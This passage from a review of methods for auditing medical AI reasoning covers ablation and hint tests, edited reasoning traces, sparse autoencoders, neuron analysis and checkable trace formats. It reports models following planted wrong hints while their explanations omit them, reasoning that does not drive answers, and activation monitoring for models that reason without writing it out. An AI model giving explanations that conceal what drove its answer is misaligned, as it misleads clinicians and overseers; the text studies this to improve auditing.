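This estimate assumes that the consistency figure is the share of runs giving the most common answer, and that the ablation runs used the same temperature. If so, random variation could account for the entire score of OpenBioLLM, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax. The other three models show an effect beyond random variation, but it is smaller than their raw scores suggest.

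Variation could also contribute to the correctness paradox. Models tend to be less stable on questions they get wrong, so those answers change more often whatever the researcher removes. The negative correlation between consistency and faithfulness is partly an artifact of the same instability. The figure of 23.3% could therefore be too high or too low.

For a single case, an auditor could run the original input 20 times and the altered input 20 times. If the model suggests a different diagnosis in two of the original runs and three of the altered ones, removing the finding has no visible effect. If the counts are two and fifteen, removing it clearly affects the diagnosis. Another 20 runs with an irrelevant phrase removed would show whether any gap in the text has the same effect. Afolabi and colleagues worry that the word "REDACTED" might itself influence the model, and recommend testing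 a neutral placeholder.

Agreement between models can't easily replace these tests. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, and they warn against treating such agreement as corroboration. The warning is reasonable, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, because repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from different wording.

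### Planting a hint

Removing cited findings can't reveal a reason that the model left out of its explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) looked for such omissions by altering each part of a case, whether or not the model had mentioned it. In one MedQA question, a Claude model's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, even though it had the largest effect on the model's decisions, at 0.32 compared with 0.10 for the next most influential concept.

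A hint test makes omissions easier to find because the researchers add the cause themselves. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of their 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. Random variation can't explain shifts this large towards one wrong option.

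Claude acknowledged the wrong hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two models never did. No model acknowledged a correct hint. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. They also asked the models for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss a hint.

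Following an explicit hint may be simple obedience, because the user has told the model the answer. In clinical use, the hint could be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. If the model then gives a confident explanation based on symptoms and test results, a doctor might take it as independent support for the letter, even though the letter determined the answer.

Other cues had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, although earlier studies had found models susceptible to the order of the options. An auditor can't assume that a model that resists one kind of cue will resist another.

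In the paper's last experiment, five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors scored ChatGPT's accuracy at 4.03 out of 5, Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49, while the laypeople rated the three almost equally. The doctors saw only the text, so their ratings measure accuracy and plausibility, although the paper presents them as assessments of faithfulness.

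### Editing the model's own reasoning

The most direct test of whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change that reasoning and let the model finish. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. They also had nine models answer without writing any reasoning, which changed accuracy by a median of only 0.4 points.

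So the models mostly didn't need the written reasoning to answer these questions. But they could still see the full question, so they could ignore the damaged text and solve the problem again. Accuracy can also stay steady when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and far less capable than current commercial systems.

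Xu and colleagues also edited the questions to test whether the reasoning changed accordingly. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and still chose acetazolamide. They made similar changes to severity, age, sex and whether a finding was present. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

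That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models were therefore usually right to keep their answers, and the criticism is about what their reasoning left out. A doctor may also not mention a change in age that doesn't affect the decision. The mountain sickness case is a clearer failure, because the model reasoned from a word that was no longer in the question.

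Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it doesn't drive a model's answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer.

Bhowal and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, reached a different result with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images. Each model wrote a short description of its findings and an answer. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the description, such as the side of the body or the size or presence of a lesion, so that the text implied a different answer. The researchers could then check whether the model switched to that particular answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether its answer changed at all.

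They delivered the same edit in two ways. They either gave the model a new prompt with the edited text labelled as evidence, or placed the text where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model continued from it as if it had written it. On questions with a fixed set of answers, LLaVA-Med followed the edit 33.3% of the time when it was presented as evidence and 73.5% when it was presented as the model's own reasoning. MedGemma's figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Whether LLaVA-Med's answers would seem to depend mostly on its reasoning therefore varies with how the edit is delivered.

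Merely telling the model that the text was its own did not have the same effect. When the researchers labelled the edit "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted it only 16.0% of the time. Studies that edit reasoning therefore need to report exactly how they return the edited text to the model.

Bhowal and colleagues also included a control that the ablation studies lacked. They reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical fact, and set the models to always pick the most probable token. Under the evidence format, rewording changed 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, far below the effect of the clinical edits. The models followed edits that swapped left and right least often. Even when the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of these swaps and MedGemma 47.4%. The samples were small, with 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for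 MedGemma, but confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they ran different tests. Most of Xu and colleagues' edits damaged the reasoning and left the model free to recover, whereas Bhowal and colleagues supplied a specific false finding and required an immediate answer. A model may not need its stated reasoning to reach an answer, yet still follow that reasoning when it clearly supports a different one. If a model follows an edited description, that doesn't prove the original description produced the original answer. But it does show that a false statement in the reasoning can affect the recommendation, which is reason enough to check the reasoning.

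### Whether a reasoning trace counts as an explanation

These experiments feed a wider dispute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a reasoning trace alone does not explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for a trace to be a faithful explanation:

- Its steps make a difference to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the reasoning given, with no ulterior cause.
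- It discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- Its logic is sound.

The last condition is debatable, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

Barez and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on the trace as a true account of the model's computation. For medical AI, the share was 40% (14 of 35 papers). The medical sample is small, but the central claims of those 14 papers would fail if the traces were unfaithful.

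In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the argument, objecting that an unmentioned hint does not prove a trace unfaithful. A trace compresses a large, parallel computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being false. In their experiments on general-knowledge questions with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful. But when they replaced those traces with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model, which showed that the reasoning had mattered even though it omitted the hint.

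They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c_h the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by showing the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, including this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor, so part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning.

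Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, the chance approached 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. It barely rose for any of the three when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata. A clinician normally sees only one trace, so its omission of a cause matters even if another sample would have included it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

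Other critics point out that some problems are too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps. On those problems, the trace is part of the computation and must influence the answer. Barez and colleagues also accept this, and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. This limits how far the exam results extend, because models that already answer around 90% of MedQA questions correctly may have little use for written reasoning there and more use for it in a complicated hospital stay. In Bolla and colleagues' study, MiniMax's causal faithfulness score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. However, there were only 23 hard questions, and instability would raise the score on those too.

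One could also object that the standard is too strict because people rationalise their decisions too. Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, and that training can push a model to conceal its aims in a way that has no close human parallel. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, which makes a stricter standard feasible.

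*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, including whether a patient had heart disease or diabetes and whether a breast cancer would return. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

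The resulting measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations remove 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the models had some access to their own decision criteria.

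This approach avoids a weakness of ablation. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one concept at a time, because such tests miss how findings interact. They drew their comparison cases from real data, so they didn't have to delete words from a question and leave a gap. But explanations that help on average can still mislead in particular cases. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and the rate was around 7% for the leading models. The patients were also described by short lists of features, which are much simpler than a hospital chart.

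For clinical use, the evidence supports treating a trace as a set of claims to check and testing its faithfulness separately. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends running faithfulness experiments alongside any scoring of the written reasoning. It calls Afolabi and colleagues' ablation study the closest existing partial solution, but notes that the study covers only multiple-choice questions. Extending the method to open-ended diagnosis would first require a rule for deciding when an answer has changed. Changing "pneumonia" to "probable bacterial pneumonia" arguably leaves the answer the same. But moving pulmonary embolism from first to fifth on the same list of diagnoses may change what the doctor does next.

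## Examining the model's internal computations

A clinician who suspects that an explanation leaves out the real cause of a model's answer can do little more than question the model again, but a researcher who has the model's weights can examine its computation. As a language model processes a case, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The researcher can record these numbers, change some of them and let the model finish its answer. The numbers have no labels, and there are a great many of them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers per token in each, so a 500-token case produces about 50 million.

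The simplest way to search a model's activations is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a case from them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen's activations for 400 cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The best probe scored a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The researchers conclude that the model has near-perfect internal knowledge and often fails to act on it.

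That conclusion is too strong. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only told these two kinds of text apart would score about 83%. The 45% is also uncertain. It comes from a keyword search of the model's answers, and a refined search raised it to 73%. Some gap probably remains, but a probe can only show that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

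### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can detect only the concepts a researcher chooses to test for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that exposed the chest-drain shortcut in X-ray models, sorts activations into features that the researcher doesn't have to specify in advance. Researchers developed it because single activations seemed impossible to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept across many units and using the same units for several concepts.

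The autoencoder is a separate network, and training it leaves the language model unchanged. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe the process:

1. Researchers choose a layer, run a large body of text through the model and record the activations, x, for each token.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of numbers, c. Most entries in c are zero. Each entry is a feature, and only a few features are active for any one token.
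3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from c. Each feature has its own fixed pattern, and the decoder adds up the patterns of the active features in proportion to their strength. The result is the reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible.

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₂² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the entries in c multiplied by α, which the researchers choose. A feature is worth activating only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. If α is too low, so many features are active that few have a clear meaning. If α is too high, the code discards information that the language model needs. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only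 the strongest few features.

The resulting features are identified only by number. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person proposes what those passages have in common. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Troponin rises in myocardial infarction but not in unstable angina, so an auditor could test the labels by giving the model two cases that differ only in whether troponin is normal or raised. If the feature is equally active in both, neither label is right, and the feature probably represents something broader, such as suspected heart disease. Metzger and colleagues also recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how well the reviewers agree.

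### Linking features to medical errors

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tried to connect such features to recognisable medical errors. They began with OpenAI's o1, which answered 63 of the 1,273 MedQA test questions incorrectly.

The researchers first traced those 63 questions to the exam banks they came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, including one that asks about a graph of a patient's heart function but doesn't show it. Another 12 had ambiguous wording that the exam banks had since corrected. One of these describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur, and its listed answer is the genetic deletion behind DiGeorge syndrome. The exam bank's corrected version adds that the baby's muscles spasm during a blood pressure reading, a sign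 of the low calcium typical of that syndrome, but MedQA still has the old version. In all, 26 of the 63 apparent failures (41%) came from faulty questions. o1 flagged none of the 26 as unanswerable or ambiguous, and the later GPT-5.2 flagged six.

Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 got wrong. The model may have answered other faulty questions correctly, by guessing or from memory, and those answers would still count as successes. The ablation studies that drew on MedQA may include some of the same faulty questions.

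Two of the researchers then read o1's reasoning on the remaining 37 questions and sorted the errors into four categories. They did the same for three other models, including DeepSeek-R1, which got 23 of the 37 wrong.

| Error category | Example | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | Stressing a lung cancer patient's asbestos exposure over his weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking | 11 | 3 |
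| Therapeutic decision | Choosing griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole | 11 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Giving heparin after a brief stroke-like attack instead of imaging the brain's blood vessels | 9 | 8 |
| Foundational principle | Misunderstanding what a P value assumes | 6 | 4 |

These counts can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers selected questions that o1 had failed. They are also counts of errors in the written reasoning, which may not have produced the answer.

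Since o1's weights are closed, Liu and colleagues looked for features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model derived from R1. They trained an autoencoder on its 19th layer, using chat logs, general reasoning traces and R1's traces for MedQA training questions that R1 had answered correctly. They then searched for the features most active around words typical of reasoning. They tested these features by steering, which means adding a fixed amount to a feature's activation while the model writes.

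| Question set | Accuracy: unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Tokens in trace: unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 1,682 | 1,886 | 2,912 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 1,287 | 1,500 | 2,457 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 670 | 861 | 2,187 |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were statistically significant, but the gain on MedMCQA was not. Steering also made the traces longer, so the model may have improved just because it wrote more. Liu and colleagues think this unlikely because raising the steering strength from 2 to 4 made the traces considerably longer with almost no further gain, and at any given strength, longer traces were no more likely to be correct. The second point is weak, because a model tends to write more on harder questions, which could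 hide a benefit from the extra writing. Prompting the unsteered model to write traces of the same length would be a more direct check. The study also had no comparison with randomly chosen features, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The link between features and error types is weaker still. Liu and colleagues sorted 15 features into five groups by apparent function, such as giving weight to important findings or following protocols, and found that these groups aligned with their error categories. But the same two people devised the error categories and labelled the features, so the match may partly reflect their way of dividing up clinical reasoning. The errors and the features also came from different models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that steering a group of features corrects the matching type of error.

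### Showing that a feature causes an error

Suppose a feature labelled "asbestos exposure" is strongly active whenever a model misses lung cancer. The feature might be causing the wrong diagnosis, or it might be active only because those patients' notes mention asbestos. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and see how the diagnosis changes. If the feature causes the error, suppressing it in the failed cases should shift the diagnosis to lung cancer, and boosting it in similar cases that the model got right should produce the same mistake. Changing random features by the same amount should have neither effect. The researcher also needs to test new cases, because a feature chosen for its association with one set of errors will show a stronger association there than elsewhere.

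In *Beyond Explainability*, the radiologist Bardia Khosravi explains a clinical example of such an intervention, published by Anthropic. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has pain under her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances. Its activations included a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision, although the question didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model shifted to bile duct and gallbladder disease and suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. The change is convincing because it was specific and made medical sense. But this is a single case, and it explains a good answer rather than an error.

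Basu and colleagues tried to correct errors this way, with much less success. Their autoencoder for Qwen had 16,384 features, of which 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. They set each of the 20 most strongly associated features to its average level across the cases where the model had detected the hazard. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

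The autoencoder may also have been poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 tokens, whereas Metzger and colleagues describe autoencoders trained on tens of billions. An average of 1,455 of the autoencoder's features, or about 9%, were active for each token, while Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread says the aim is for only "a very small fraction" to be active. The result still shows how little an association proves, but it is only weak evidence that better features would also fail.

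Another of their experiments shows why random controls matter. It used Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through named medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both changes also disrupted more than half of the 47 correct detections, so they seem to have changed the model's answers indiscriminately.

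The best method in the study changed Qwen's activations directly instead of using features. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations in detected and missed hazards, then added a large multiple of it as the model wrote. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted four of the 65 correct detections. However, they calculated the difference from the same cases they tested it on, and those counts don't include harmless cases that the altered model might wrongly flag. Basu and colleagues also propose a more cautious method, in which a probe reads the activations and flags cases for human review without changing the model's answer. That seems more practical for a hospital, since a false alarm would take up a reviewer's time but wouldn't change the advice.

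### Reading neurons directly

Work published in 2026 questions whether researchers need an autoencoder. Researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons, the units that already exist inside each layer of a language model, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons are understandable. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% in one open model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

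In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported supporting evidence from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about password-cracking software and to a seemingly unrelated one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

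Two other studies bear on how far an auditor could rely on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description used in a clinical audit would have to distinguish a heart attack from unstable angina.

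The main advantage of neurons for an auditor is that they need no extra training. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one autoencoder costs $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, and that trying several settings can easily cost more than $10,000. Each layer also needs its own autoencoder. Using neurons avoids this expense and the errors introduced by reconstructing the model's activations. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering models, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers could now repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment with neurons to see whether the same kinds of reasoning emerge.

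Neurons still need labels and causal tests, and a model has many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An auditor who switches off one neuron and sees no change therefore faces the same redundancy problem as one who deletes a single finding from a case. This work concerns general-purpose models, and it is an open question whether the neurons behind a diagnosis are as easy to interpret.

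### Who can use these methods

A hospital that uses a closed commercial model can't apply these methods, and studying an open model won't help much, because features found in one model don't carry over directly to another. Developers have a growing reason to use these methods on their own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to break models down completely to more immediate safety work, including monitoring activations. One reason for the shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A contract that gives a hospital access to stored traces after a serious event could also require the developer to examine the activations.

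Metzger and colleagues imagine showing clinicians a model's most important features inside the electronic health record, but no published trial appears to have tested such a display in patient care. They describe autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, not for confirming that its advice is safe. For example, an active "interstitial edema" feature suggests that the model has represented fluid in the lungs, but the clinician still has to check the scan to find out whether the patient has it.

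## Reasoning written in a format that software can check

Developers can also make reasoning easier to audit by having a system write it as separate steps that a program can read. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the early 1970s, already reasoned in such steps. It helped doctors identify the bacteria behind severe infections and choose antibiotics, using if-then rules that its builders wrote by hand. To answer a question, such as which organism was present, it looked for relevant rules and asked the doctor for any facts those rules needed.

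To help with debugging, Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how the team realised that an English version would also give a doctor a partial justification for the program's question. MYCIN could later list the rules behind a conclusion, or name the rule that made it ask for a particular fact. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

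MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design, because they showed the rules the program had actually used. But they could be shallow, because, as Clancey pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, such rules condense an understanding of disease that the program lacks. For example, a rule might bar tetracycline for children under eight without recording that the drug stains growing teeth, so MYCIN could show a doctor the rule but not the reason for it.

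A language model can explain the problem with tetracycline, and it can read a referral letter without anyone first writing rules for every disease. But it has no list of executed rules it can show, so its explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer. Several research groups have tried to make a language model's reasoning partly checkable, as MYCIN's was, while keeping its ability to read.

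### Semi-structured reasoning

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write reasoning traces that look like computer code. Each step has a name from a small, task-specific vocabulary, and the trace marks the step's inputs and outputs. The format is only semi-structured because a computer can't run it. The model writes every output itself, including the results of any arithmetic.

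The CHA2DS2-VASc score shows how this could work. Doctors use it to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74. It gives two points for an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. A woman of 76 with high blood pressure and diabetes therefore scores 5. A trace of her case might look like this:

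```
find_facts(notes)                   -> female, 76, hypertension, diabetes
score("heart failure", not found)   -> 0
score("hypertension", yes)          -> 1
score("age", 76)                    -> 2
score("diabetes", yes)              -> 1
score("stroke or clot", not found)  -> 0
score("vascular disease", not found)-> 0
score("sex", female)                -> 1
add_points(0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1)     -> 5
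```

A program can read the points and the total directly from this format, whereas in an ordinary paragraph with the same information, it would have to work out which numbers were points and which sentence gave the total.

The simplest check is a hand-written audit, a short program that looks for a specific flaw. For this score, it could confirm that every criterion appears once, each has a permitted number of points, and the total equals the sum of those points. A trace that lists the points above but gives a total of 4 would fail, and the program can find that error without access to the patient's notes.

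A language model can draft such programs from a description of the score, which saves work for a hospital that uses dozens of them. But the model may encode a scoring rule incorrectly, so someone should test each program on traces with known errors before relying on it.

Hand-written and model-written audits find only the flaws that someone thought to look for. Leng and colleagues also used typicality audits, which learn the usual patterns of steps from many traces and flag unusual ones. A simple version estimates how often each step follows another and multiplies the probabilities:

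P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the names of the steps in order. If models almost never go straight from finding facts to adding points, a trace that does so gets a low probability. A low probability can expose a flaw nobody anticipated, but an unusual trace may be sound. A common mistake will also look normal in a typicality audit, such as skipping vascular disease when the model does so in most of its traces.

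Across ten benchmarks, the semi-structured models beat baselines of similar size by nearly ten percentage points on the kinds of task they were trained for. They were also competitive with specialised models on medical benchmarks outside their training, so writing in a fixed format doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Both the hand-written and the typicality audits flagged probable errors. On medical calculations, the most common flaws were adding the points wrongly and skipping a scoring rule. These flaws are also among the easiest for a program to detect, which may partly explain why the audits found them most often.

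### What a passing trace can miss

Suppose the woman's notes include a letter from another hospital that mentions a mini-stroke three years ago. Her true score is then 7. If the model overlooks the letter, it writes the same trace shown above, which passes every check because its steps are consistent with one another.

The mistake may not change her treatment, since guidelines recommend an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) at either score. But for a 60-year-old man with no other risk factors, missing a mini-stroke would lower the score from 2 to 0 and remove the usual reason to prescribe the drug.

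A stricter format could require an exact quotation from the notes for every finding. Software could then confirm that each quotation appears in the notes, which would catch invented findings. This check wouldn't catch the missed mini-stroke, because the model has nothing to quote when it records "not found".

A second, independent reading of the notes has a better chance of catching an oversight. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* to check MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which models read case reports and calculate 55 kinds of medical score or measurement. They had a model recalculate each answer five times without showing it the original answer. They accepted a result in 887 of 1,047 cases, where either at least four runs agreed or three agreed and another came close. A hospital could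 compare a trace with independent readings in the same way, although all the readings might overlook the same letter.

The format also needs a way to record that information is missing. Ye and colleagues found 66 cases in which the model concluded that the requested figure could not be calculated from the notes. One question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. If a format requires a number, the model will supply one. A yes-or-no field causes a similar problem, because "no vascular disease" could mean that a doctor ruled it out or that nobody mentioned it.

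The reference answers and scoring programs can be wrong too. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 27% of the original MedCalc-Bench answers were probably wrong, partly because its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the patients' details. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 and with the original in 10. Because of how these cases were chosen, the counts don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, but they suggest that the recalculated answers were usually better.

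*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator programs. In one program, a misspelt field name, "liver_diease", meant that patients with liver disease never received the points for it. A hospital audit built on that program would reject correct traces and approve incorrect ones for these patients.

Even a correctly written rule may apply only at a certain time or place. Ye and colleagues give the example of converting a methadone dose to an equivalent morphine dose. Older US guidance uses a factor of 12 for daily doses above 60 mg, while current guidance uses 4.7, so 70 mg of methadone becomes either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version of the stroke score without the point for female sex. Without the mini-stroke, the woman would score 4 on that version,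 so a total of 4 could be an arithmetic mistake or a correct use of the newer version. An auditor can tell which only if the trace lists the individual points and names the version.

### Checking calculations step by step

Most tests of medical calculation have graded only the final number. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, used a language model as a judge to check the work behind it. They started with MedCalc-Bench, removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and kept 940. The judge checked whether the model had chosen the right formula, taken the right values from the notes, done the arithmetic correctly and given the right final answer. A response counted as correct only if it passed all four checks:

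κ = V(F) ∧ V(E) ∧ V(C) ∧ V(A)

V is true if a step passes. F, E, C and A stand for the formula, the extracted values, the calculation and the answer, and ∧ means "and".

GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this method. If both figures refer to the same 940 cases, about 180 answers that would have earned credit for the final number failed at least one check. The gap shows how much a test of final answers can overlook, though the scores themselves are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have overtaken it.

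Faulty reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The original test accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted only small rounding differences in the arithmetic. For an answer of 10.65, the permitted error shrank from about 0.53 to 0.005, so some responses may have failed only because of how they were rounded. The reference values may also have caused failures, since Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the cases and Ye and colleagues later judged that about 27% of the original answers were likely wrong.

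The judge could also make mistakes. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts 90.2% of the time about the formula, 88.1% about the arithmetic and 97.8% about the final answer. Agreement was lowest for the values taken from the notes, at 78.3%, while the experts agreed with each other about these values 84.8% of the time. Because a response must pass all four checks, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of correct steps at each check, independently, would reject about 19% of flawless responses.

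Wang and colleagues then tried to prevent the errors with a system called MedRaC. It looks up the formula, has the language model write a short program that applies it, and runs the program. The table shows how many errors the judge found in responses from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Type of error | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | MedRaC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 170 |
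| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 237 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 223 |

MedRaC removed most of the formula and arithmetic errors but far fewer of the errors in reading the notes. GPT-4o's results show the same weakness. On calculations that use an equation, GPT-4o scored 64.4% with MedRaC and 54.2% when the prompt instead included one worked example. On scores that add up points, like CHA2DS2-VASc, it scored 51.0% with MedRaC and 62.2% with the worked example. Wang and colleagues suggest the example helps because it shows how to turn a patient's notes into points.

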